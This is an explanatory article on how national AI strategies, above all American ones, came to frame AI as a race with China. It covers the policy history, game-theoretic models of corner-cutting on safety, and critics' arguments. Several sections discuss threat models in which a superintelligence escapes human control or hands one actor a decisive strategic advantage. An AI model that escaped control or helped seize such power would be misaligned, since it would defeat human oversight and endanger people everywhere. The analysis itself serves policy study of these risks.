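# The "AI race" framing in national AI strategies and its critics

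## How did national AI strategies come to speak of a race?

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to get it, usually through some mix of research money, training, computing power, regulation and military use. Most strategies discuss competitiveness. Since 2017 some governments, above all that of the United States, have gone further and described AI as a race between nations, with China as the main rival. This "race framing" treats AI development as a contest that one side will win and the others lose. Critics, beginning with Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2018, argue that the framing can itself do harm. Defenders answer that the rivalry is real and that a lead over China protects both security and safety.

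Competitiveness is easily confused with a race because both involve wanting to be ahead, but a race has an end, and somebody gets there first. A country can have a strong car industry while its neighbours have strong ones too, and nobody expects that contest to end on a particular day. In a race, time is scarce, so even a month's delay seems to help the rival.

American officials have defined winning the AI race in two quite different ways, neither of which appears in the earliest documents, so it is useful to ask how any strategy that mentions a race defines winning. In the race to AGI, the winner is the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. In the diffusion race, the winner is the country whose AI technology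 is used by the most people and businesses around the world.

### China's plan of 2017 and its foreign readers

On July 20, 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), lists targets in three steps:

| By | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
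|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced countries | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | "The world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted to "build China's first-mover advantage". It said other countries had begun the competition. The major developed countries were already treating AI as a matter of national strength, it argued, so China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". Its language was martial and its goal was clearly first place, with China "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" by 2030.

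But the pages of the State Council's plan that set out the strategic situation and the objectives do not contain the word "race", at least in English. They name no country that China must overtake and describe no point after which other countries would have lost. The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and lagged in high-end chips. It encouraged foreign companies to open AI research centres in China and Chinese companies to work with leading laboratories abroad.

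The passages on safety are longer than later American commentary might suggest. The State Council listed lost jobs, violations of privacy and trouble in international relations among the possible effects of AI, and told officials to "minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". By 2025 it wanted a first set of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI security. It also asked for an ethical code for developers, a system for holding designers accountable, and international cooperation on shared problems such as "robot alienation and safety supervision". Some of this concerns the safety of the state more than that of its citizens. The State Council also hoped that AI would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to help maintain social stability. But it did not treat caution as a handicap in the competition anywhere in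 these passages.

The plan's translators disagreed about how to interpret it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, Rogier Creemers argued that the plan was "not a moonshot" with one clear objective but closer to a child's Christmas list, with some items included only to placate a large bureaucracy. Creemers thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, since Beijing was focused on domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that any one nation could lead in AI as a whole, because so many applications depend on local language and local data. By contrast, Elsa Kania argued in the same brief that China's leaders saw AI as a core part of international competition and that China might surpass the United States.

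These readings fit together better than they seem to. Kania was right that Beijing wanted to lead, and the text bears that out. What the text does not supply is the part where one country's success is everyone else's defeat, and foreign readers added that quickly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to the plan with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, in which they described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. (The article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, is itself a critic's work: its writer is a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's.)

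On September 1, 2017, six weeks after the Chinese plan, Russian President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren by video link, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." WIRED covered the remark under the headline *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017), and the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. The rest of what Putin said received less attention. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that Putin had also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and had promised that Russia would share its know-how if it came to lead.

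### From leadership to the largest possible lead

The first American strategy was comparatively calm. President Donald Trump's executive order of February 2019, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), does not use the word "race" or name China. It was mainly about competitiveness, though it also told agencies to protect the country's technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Trump declared that "continued American leadership in AI is of paramount importance". The order treated leadership as a position the United States already held and had to keep, and it set no target date. Its five principles also included public trust and civil liberties.

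The tone hardened in 2021 with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members that advised Congress and the president. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote, "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." They cited China's ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade, which restated the Chinese plan's 2030 target but added the United States as the opponent. They devoted much of the letter to arguing for spending, including $40 billion for AI research as "a modest down payment", perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and hundreds of billions in the years to come.

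The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more careful with the race metaphor than many who have used it since. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* says that "the race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon", because AI is not a single breakthrough. Schmidt and Work wanted to "race together with partners" on things like vaccines. The commission told Congress that the United States could compete without ending joint research with China or cutting off all trade in technology, as Jodi Xu Klein reported for the *South China Morning Post*. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same report, still described a competition to "embrace" and "organize to win", but it was hard to say what event would count as winning.

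In September 2022, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in US policy on export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Washington had been content to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies. For advanced chips, Sullivan said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Under the old policy, Washington could let a rival advance as long as the United States advanced too, but seeking the largest possible lead gives it a reason to hold the rival back.

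Three weeks later the administration did so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out the rules. Companies now needed a licence to sell China certain high-performance chips or to supply parts for its supercomputers. They also needed one to equip a Chinese factory making chips beyond set thresholds, such as logic chips of advanced design at 16 nanometres or below. If the factory was Chinese-owned, officials would start from a presumption of refusal. Americans also needed a licence to help a factory making such chips.

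The official reasons for the American trade restriction were weapons, military planning and surveillance. But Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, also supported it by noting that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", a target from a Chinese planning document.

### AGI becomes the finish line

A lead as large as possible still has no end. The idea of AGI supplied one, by way of an argument that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the "dominance doctrine". It runs in steps:

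1. At some point AI systems can do most of the work of AI research themselves.
2. From then on progress feeds on itself, so whoever crosses that threshold first, even by a little, pulls further and further away.
3. The leader turns its advantage into new weapons and defences, perhaps good enough to disable a rival's nuclear forces.
4. The leader then holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals lastingly.

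If all four steps hold, second place is worth very little and AI is a race in the strict sense. As Amadori and colleagues point out, the argument also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. The argument depends most on the second step, because without it a small lead stays small and the contest doesn't end on any particular day.

According to Transformer, this reasoning took hold in the Biden administration after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Officials and advisers came to think that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to have it would keep its lead. Industry figures made the same case in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the AI developer OpenAI, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, another AI developer, proposed that a group of democracies scale up quickly while denying rivals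 the chips they needed. In January 2025 reporters at *Axios*, drawing on background conversations with Biden's senior staff, described every move as "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

The race to AGI is less prominent in the administration's published documents than in those conversations. The administration issued the 2022 chip rules with no mention of AGI. Biden's main executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" rather than a call to race. Sullivan later summed up the approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition" so that it would not become a conflict. It seems that the race to AGI shaped how Biden's people talked and perhaps why they acted, but that they mostly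 kept it out of the official text.

The bluntest official version of the race framing came two weeks after Trump won the 2024 election. In *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission set a very high bar for AGI, describing it as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that the commission ranked this recommendation first of the 32 it made that year. For Reuters, Martina and Tong (2024) noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. They also quoted one of its members, Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, as saying that "China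 is racing towards AGI." The recommendation makes much less sense if that claim was false.

### Diffusion takes its place

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration kept the language of a race but changed the goal. The cover of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 carries the tagline "Winning the Race", as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts, whereas in 2021 the race had been only a figure of speech. The plan's first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". Several people around the plan did not believe in the earlier goal of AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack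 is the full set of products that AI depends on, from chips and data storage to models. In the plan, the administration offered it to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

Chip policy shows most clearly why it matters which race is meant. Every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival in a race to AGI, but in a diffusion race the same sale can help the United States by keeping Chinese developers on American hardware. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with Biden's export limits. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials promptly told developers not to buy it, and a few weeks later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. Former officials from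 Trump's first term, who still thought in terms of a race to AGI, called the sales "a strategic misstep".

The change was incomplete. In the same plan, the administration pledged to "prevent our adversaries from using our innovations to their own ends", which, as Phenomenal World observed, is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's explanation. The struggle over who supplies the world was also only partly new. Biden's short-lived "AI Diffusion Rule" had already sorted countries into tiers for access to American chips, though it was meant to ration the technology rather than sell it as widely as possible, as the new plan was.

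The European Union worries about the same rivals but mostly stops short of describing a race. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the European Commission set out to make Europe "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence", a phrase that leaves room for other leaders. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has spoken of "de-risking" economic ties with China, and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness emphasizes fragile supply chains and an "innovation gap". The fear in these documents is of dependence and of falling behind. Europe had these concerns before AI, and, unlike a race, they have no single moment that settles them for good.

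Both definitions of winning remain in use in Washington. In 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, which makes safety part of the diffusion race. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which sounds more like Sullivan in 2022. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's version from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It closely resembles Putin's sentence of nine years earlier, but it omits his warning about monopoly and does not specify what there is to win.

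## Could talk of a race make AI more dangerous?

Less than four months after China published its plan, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), two researchers at the University of Cambridge, had drafted *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They examined the risks of both "the AI race narrative" and "an actual competitive race". They worried that people would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely.

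Talk of a race can cause harm even when no race exists. A government that believes it is in one may treat a safety test or an international meeting as lost time, even if no rival is close. An actual race gives developers a reason to skimp on safety, whatever people call it. The end of a race may bring further harm, because the winner could hold power that nobody can check or have built something it cannot control. Calmer language helps directly with the first problem, but it helps with the other two only if the way people talk affects whether countries race.

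Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", pointing to companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and to China's ambitions. In the lecture slides *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed many separate competitions, including those for talent, business uses, emerging markets and military applications, and granted that "competition can drive innovation". One can accept all of that and still object to treating these contests as one race with one winner.

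Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wanted AI researchers to help respond to these risks, and looked for ways of framing AI development that would "foster collaboration and responsible progress". Later work by Rendall and colleagues could support such a framing. They argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so every state has a reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies throughout the Cold War, but the United States still shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

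### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to explain why anyone would cut corners on a technology that might kill them too. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

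A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much it minds the other team winning. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by d. To overtake a leader running at safety s, the trailing team must drop its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to undercut when

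s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, or, rearranged, s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = d/e, or full safety if d/e is more than 1.

With d = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the trailing team could drop to about 0.3 and expect a payoff of 0.3, against 0.1 for letting the leader win. The trailing team would therefore undercut, and the leader would have to lower its safety again. At 0.25, both options are worth 0.05 to the trailing team, so the undercutting stops.

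Halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.5, and so does doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4. Critics of the race framing can therefore cite the model to argue for building trust, and defenders can cite it to argue for getting further ahead. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

But the same policy can change both the lead and enmity. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, safety is 0.5. If the leading country then pushes hard and raises its lead to 0.3 but enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375. A larger lead increases safety only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion than the lead.

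Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, but the condition above depends on how much the *trailing* team minds losing. If the United States is ahead, Beijing's fear of an American victory is what matters. American officials who talk about "dominance" to rally voters at home may do little to increase that fear, unless Chinese leaders take them at their word.

That last step lies outside the model, in which enmity is a number fixed at the start. Anyone who uses the model to argue against race talk has to add the assumption that such talk raises enmity, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the model. The model also assumes that the first AI is so powerful that coming first is what counts, so it describes the race to AGI much better than the diffusion race.

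One of its results suggests another way talk could do harm. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. For two teams with maximal enmity, when capability can vary as widely as caution, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either one's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. With five teams and full knowledge, it is 83%. If that carries over to real life, publicity about how close a rival has come could be harmful even when it is accurate and polite. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that any agreement would need.

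### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for getting ahead in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Much of it is about safety. Aschenbrenner expected that at some critical moment developers would have to slow down, perhaps for six months, or move a large share of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it trustworthy. A country two years ahead of its rival could "cash in" part of its lead, the d in the model, to do this, but a country two months ahead wouldn't have enough time.

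Aschenbrenner argued that democracies should hold the lead because superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. He used the Gulf War to illustrate such a gap. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, and the coalition lost 292 people. He also feared that one party's rule could become permanent in a dictatorship, because robotic police and soldiers who always obey would prevent the coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships.

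Aschenbrenner considered a treaty "fanciful". He argued that Cold War arms control worked because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more gave little advantage. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating. He therefore thought the United States should first make sure of winning and only then offer China a deal, in which China would accept safety rules in exchange for non-interference and a share of the benefits.

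In 2024 Dario Amodei called a proposed coalition of democracies an "entente" and wanted it to achieve "robust military superiority". *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests.

Amodei has since changed position on speed, though less so on China. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of holding the rival back and using the time for safety. The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" targeting China, according to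 The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). An editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but this is the reaction one would expect if measures that protect a lead also raise enmity, even when they are proposed alongside a slowdown.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant Aschenbrenner's main premise that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage (they call it a decisive military advantage). They also assume that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these same assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

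They begin with war. If a rival's project would leave China at America's mercy, China has every reason to stop it before it is finished, by cyberattack, by bombing data centres or worse. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides its project. This is hard when the project needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
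- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and there is no comfortable lead to spend on safety.

The third point most weakens Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires the United States to build a long lead while China does nothing to stop it. Aschenbrenner recognized the danger, writing that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", and proposed to address it with the deal that Washington would offer once its victory was clear. But the most dangerous time is presumably just before that, when China can see that it is losing and can still act to prevent it.

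Espionage adds to the danger. Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were easy for Chinese spies to steal secrets from and wanted to lock them down. Katzke and Futerman answer that if theft stays possible, China will keep pace and the American lead will disappear, but if theft becomes impossible, China's only remaining option will be to attack.

They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that a decisive lead would require extremely fast progress, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. If progress were slow, others would catch up. They also apply the fear of dictatorship to the United States itself. The company, official or agency that controlled an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too, and could use it to carry out a coup.

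All this changes the game the two countries are playing. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with these payoffs for one state:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Here a state does best to hold back if the other state does, and to race if the other races, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice as long as a state thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

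The numbers are only illustrations, and the result depends mostly on the 2. Someone who believes, with Aschenbrenner, that a country far enough ahead could win safely would replace it with a number above 10, making the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how little distrust it takes to set off a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence itself.

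The argument depends on whether each side can check that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think the required data centres would be too large to hide, but they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make checking harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) as a whole treats traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI. Aschenbrenner's pessimism about treaties looks better founded than the rest of his plan.

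Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Katzke and Futerman without accepting all of Aschenbrenner's picture. They point out that at most one country can win a race to AGI, and it may not be the United States. They are less sure about preventive war, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and one nuclear power seems unlikely to attack another over what looks like harmless research. But military AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis. It is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

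They also question whether a country with a lead would use it to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. They quote a 2025 warning, written by Eric Schmidt and two others, that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival, which in the model would be an enmity close to 1. Four years earlier, Schmidt had chaired the commission that told Congress "we must win".

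### If no lead is decisive

Many people doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how "a marginal advantage on a frontier model" would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

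The Manhattan Trap's argument doesn't apply to these doubters, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this. They write that if progress is gradual, other countries can keep up and nobody needs to bomb a data centre. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from the wish to keep a general technological advantage over China, which they took to be the dominant view in American politics in 2024. An official who holds that view, and wants export controls for the same reasons as any other restriction on military technology, would find no reason in the paper to change position.

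But the same official also no longer has the best reason to hurry. If coming second is tolerable, it makes no sense to accept a large risk of disaster to avoid it, and a two-year lead is an ordinary advantage.

Rendall and colleagues' argument about losing control of an AI still holds, because that danger requires the AI to be very capable but doesn't require any country to have pulled ahead of the others. The danger of war also remains in part, because it depends on what governments believe. A Chinese leader who wrongly thought that an American laboratory was about to make China's nuclear weapons useless would have the same reason to attack as one who was right, and talk of a race spreads that belief.

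### Can a prophecy of a race fulfil itself?

In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge announced a collection of essays against treating AI as a contest that only one side can win. The contributors include Lawrence Freedman, Wendy Hall and Kono Taro, a former foreign minister of Japan. They warn that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because of "its ability to become self-fulfilling", as Computer Weekly reported in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly calls Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* "performative" because it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

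One objection is that the United States and China would be rivals even if nobody called it a race. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two countries. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to recognise the importance of AGI as AI began to write software and companies built trillion-dollar data centres, so no American speech would be needed. Companies would also cut corners without encouragement from governments. In September, Amodei wrote of "a race to the bottom" and attributed it to commercial causes.

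This objection succeeds against the claim that talk *created* the rivalry. China's State Council already wanted to be first in AI in 2017, before most of the American race talk, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded from the start that the shifts in strategy were real.

Rivals can compete for decades without believing that there is a finish line, but talk of a race can convince them that there is one. Whether this changes their behavior depends on their incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race whatever they expect of each other, so the talk has no effect. In a trust dilemma, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two states that would have held back can end up racing because each became convinced that the other would, even if neither has grown more hostile. Anyone who says that talk makes no difference is therefore assuming that racing is the better choice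 even when the other side holds back, which Katzke and Futerman deny.

None of these critics has measured the effect. Doing so would take evidence that a government changed its plans because of what a rival said rather than what it built, bought or banned, and words and actions usually come together. The 2022 chip rules, for example, followed Jake Sullivan's speech so closely that Chinese officials could respond to the rules rather than his wording. American rhetoric probably matters less in Beijing than American export controls. It may matter more in Washington, where it can make pausing or negotiating look like surrender.

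Talk of a race between countries can also be a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the rival has not yet decided to race. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is visibly racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. If they are wrong and Chinese leaders are already racing, American talk can no longer start a race, though it could still make the race more reckless.

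## Is China running the race that Washington describes?

An American official who says that China is racing the United States in AI may be making any of three claims. The mildest is that China competes in AI, which nobody disputes. A stronger claim is that China wants to lead the world in AI, as the State Council announced in 2017. The strongest is that China is trying to build AGI before anyone else to gain lasting dominance over its rivals. People often defend the strongest claim with evidence that China is competitive or ambitious, but that isn't enough to establish it.

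Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects Washington's description in a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A 2025 draft by Ó hÉigeartaigh, excerpted by Amadori and colleagues, argues that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that people in China mostly don't describe AI competition that way. On this account, there is a race to AGI, but it is mostly among American companies.

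The race story could be true even if it came from Americans with something to sell. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they still saw no sign of a major investment of that kind. They added that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods probably can't reach it. But they called the rivalry between the two countries inevitable for now.

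### What Beijing asks its officials to do

Public plans are imperfect evidence of what leaders want, but Chinese ministries, banks and provincial governments use them as guidance. The most comprehensive one on AI since 2017 is the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI+. Its numerical targets are about use, with smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It also lists many areas of application, including crop breeding, elder care, insurance and public tenders. As Transformer points out, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and it resembles the "Internet+" initiative of 2015.

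If this is a race, it is the diffusion race, and China is running it mostly at home. But the State Council also wants "internationally influential open-source projects" and offers to help poorer countries build up their AI. Anyone can download and adapt open-source models, so a country that gives away good ones can win users abroad quickly. China is therefore a real competitor to the American technology that David Sacks hopes the world will run on.

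The timing of AI+ is also evidence against the claim that China is racing to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that Beijing redoubled its push for adoption after the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek had released models in 2024 that matched Western frontier performance. Chinese leaders therefore already knew that their companies could get close to the frontier when they asked factories and hospitals to use more AI.

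The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, is harder to interpret. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa's count in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists published by DigiChina. The planners also promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. An online post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* acknowledges that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

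The planners also use a weak verb for AGI. They demand "decisive breakthroughs" in "key core technologies", but AGI is only something to "explore". Still, half a sentence on AGI is more than AI+ contained seven months earlier, and it came after Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 draft. Johanna Costigan seems about right when she says in the DigiChina forum that Beijing's signals on AGI are sparse, and that both their sparseness and their existence are telling.

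Transformer also discusses the usual Chinese translation of AGI, 通用人工智能. It more literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people. The wording is weak evidence of anyone's intentions, because the English "general" is equally bland and English speakers got used to it. But it makes the five-year plan harder to interpret, since a planner who used the term may have meant something much less dramatic than Altman does.

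China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. No country won any of these technologies at a single moment, so the comparison fits badly with the idea of a finish line. It still implies high stakes, because steam increased Britain's power in the world. Rebecca Arcesati argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an article for the think tank MERICS, that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

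China's ambitions are still large. Its planners promise "extraordinary measures" to help the country become a global leader in AI and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Chorzempa found military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and saw striking similarities to Trump's AI Action Plan, including constant calls to "accelerate". But Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

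Some of the fiercer language is about more than AI. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the call to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition" appears in an opening survey of the whole national situation, in the same paragraph as an instruction to officials to "focus on managing our own affairs well". It is easy to find a rival in the plan, but, as in 2017, there is no defined point at which the rival has lost.

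Beijing's approach to regulation offers mixed evidence on whether China is running the race that Washington describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to work on a national AI law since 2023 and to a 2024 Communist Party resolution that proposed a system for overseeing AI security. These steps would be surprising from a government intent on avoiding any delay. But Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, explained in the DigiChina forum that the new plan also endorses "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let companies go ahead without first requiring proof that AI is safe, and step in once concrete risks appear.

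### Too little intent, or too few chips?

A state that wanted to reach AGI first would need enormous computing power in one place, but Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise it. This needs qualifying, because the State Council calls in AI+ for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and an integrated national computing network, and the five-year plan repeats both.

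Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, explained in the DigiChina forum that local governments built data centres to meet official targets, often without checking demand, and that many now have spare capacity. The network pools this capacity so that the state can send work to whichever machines are idle. Schaefer sees this as a response to American export controls, a way to get more use out of the chips that China already has.

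Chinese planners want to pool computing power so that it is "accessible to all" and cheaper for small firms. A country that was short of advanced chips and determined to build AGI first would instead have to give the best ones to one or two laboratories and leave everyone else without. China's very large clusters still deserve watching, because engineers could use them to train a frontier model as easily as to serve factories.

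The figures on spending are poor. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised, including its stock market flotation, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. This sets one company's entire funding against one investor's investment in another, and it leaves out both the Chinese state and Alibaba, which can pay for AI from its other businesses. Amadori and colleagues mention a Chinese government announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics. Chinese banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan to small and medium-sized technology firms by the end of 2025, according to Paul Triolo in the DigiChina forum, though most of that presumably has little to do with frontier models.

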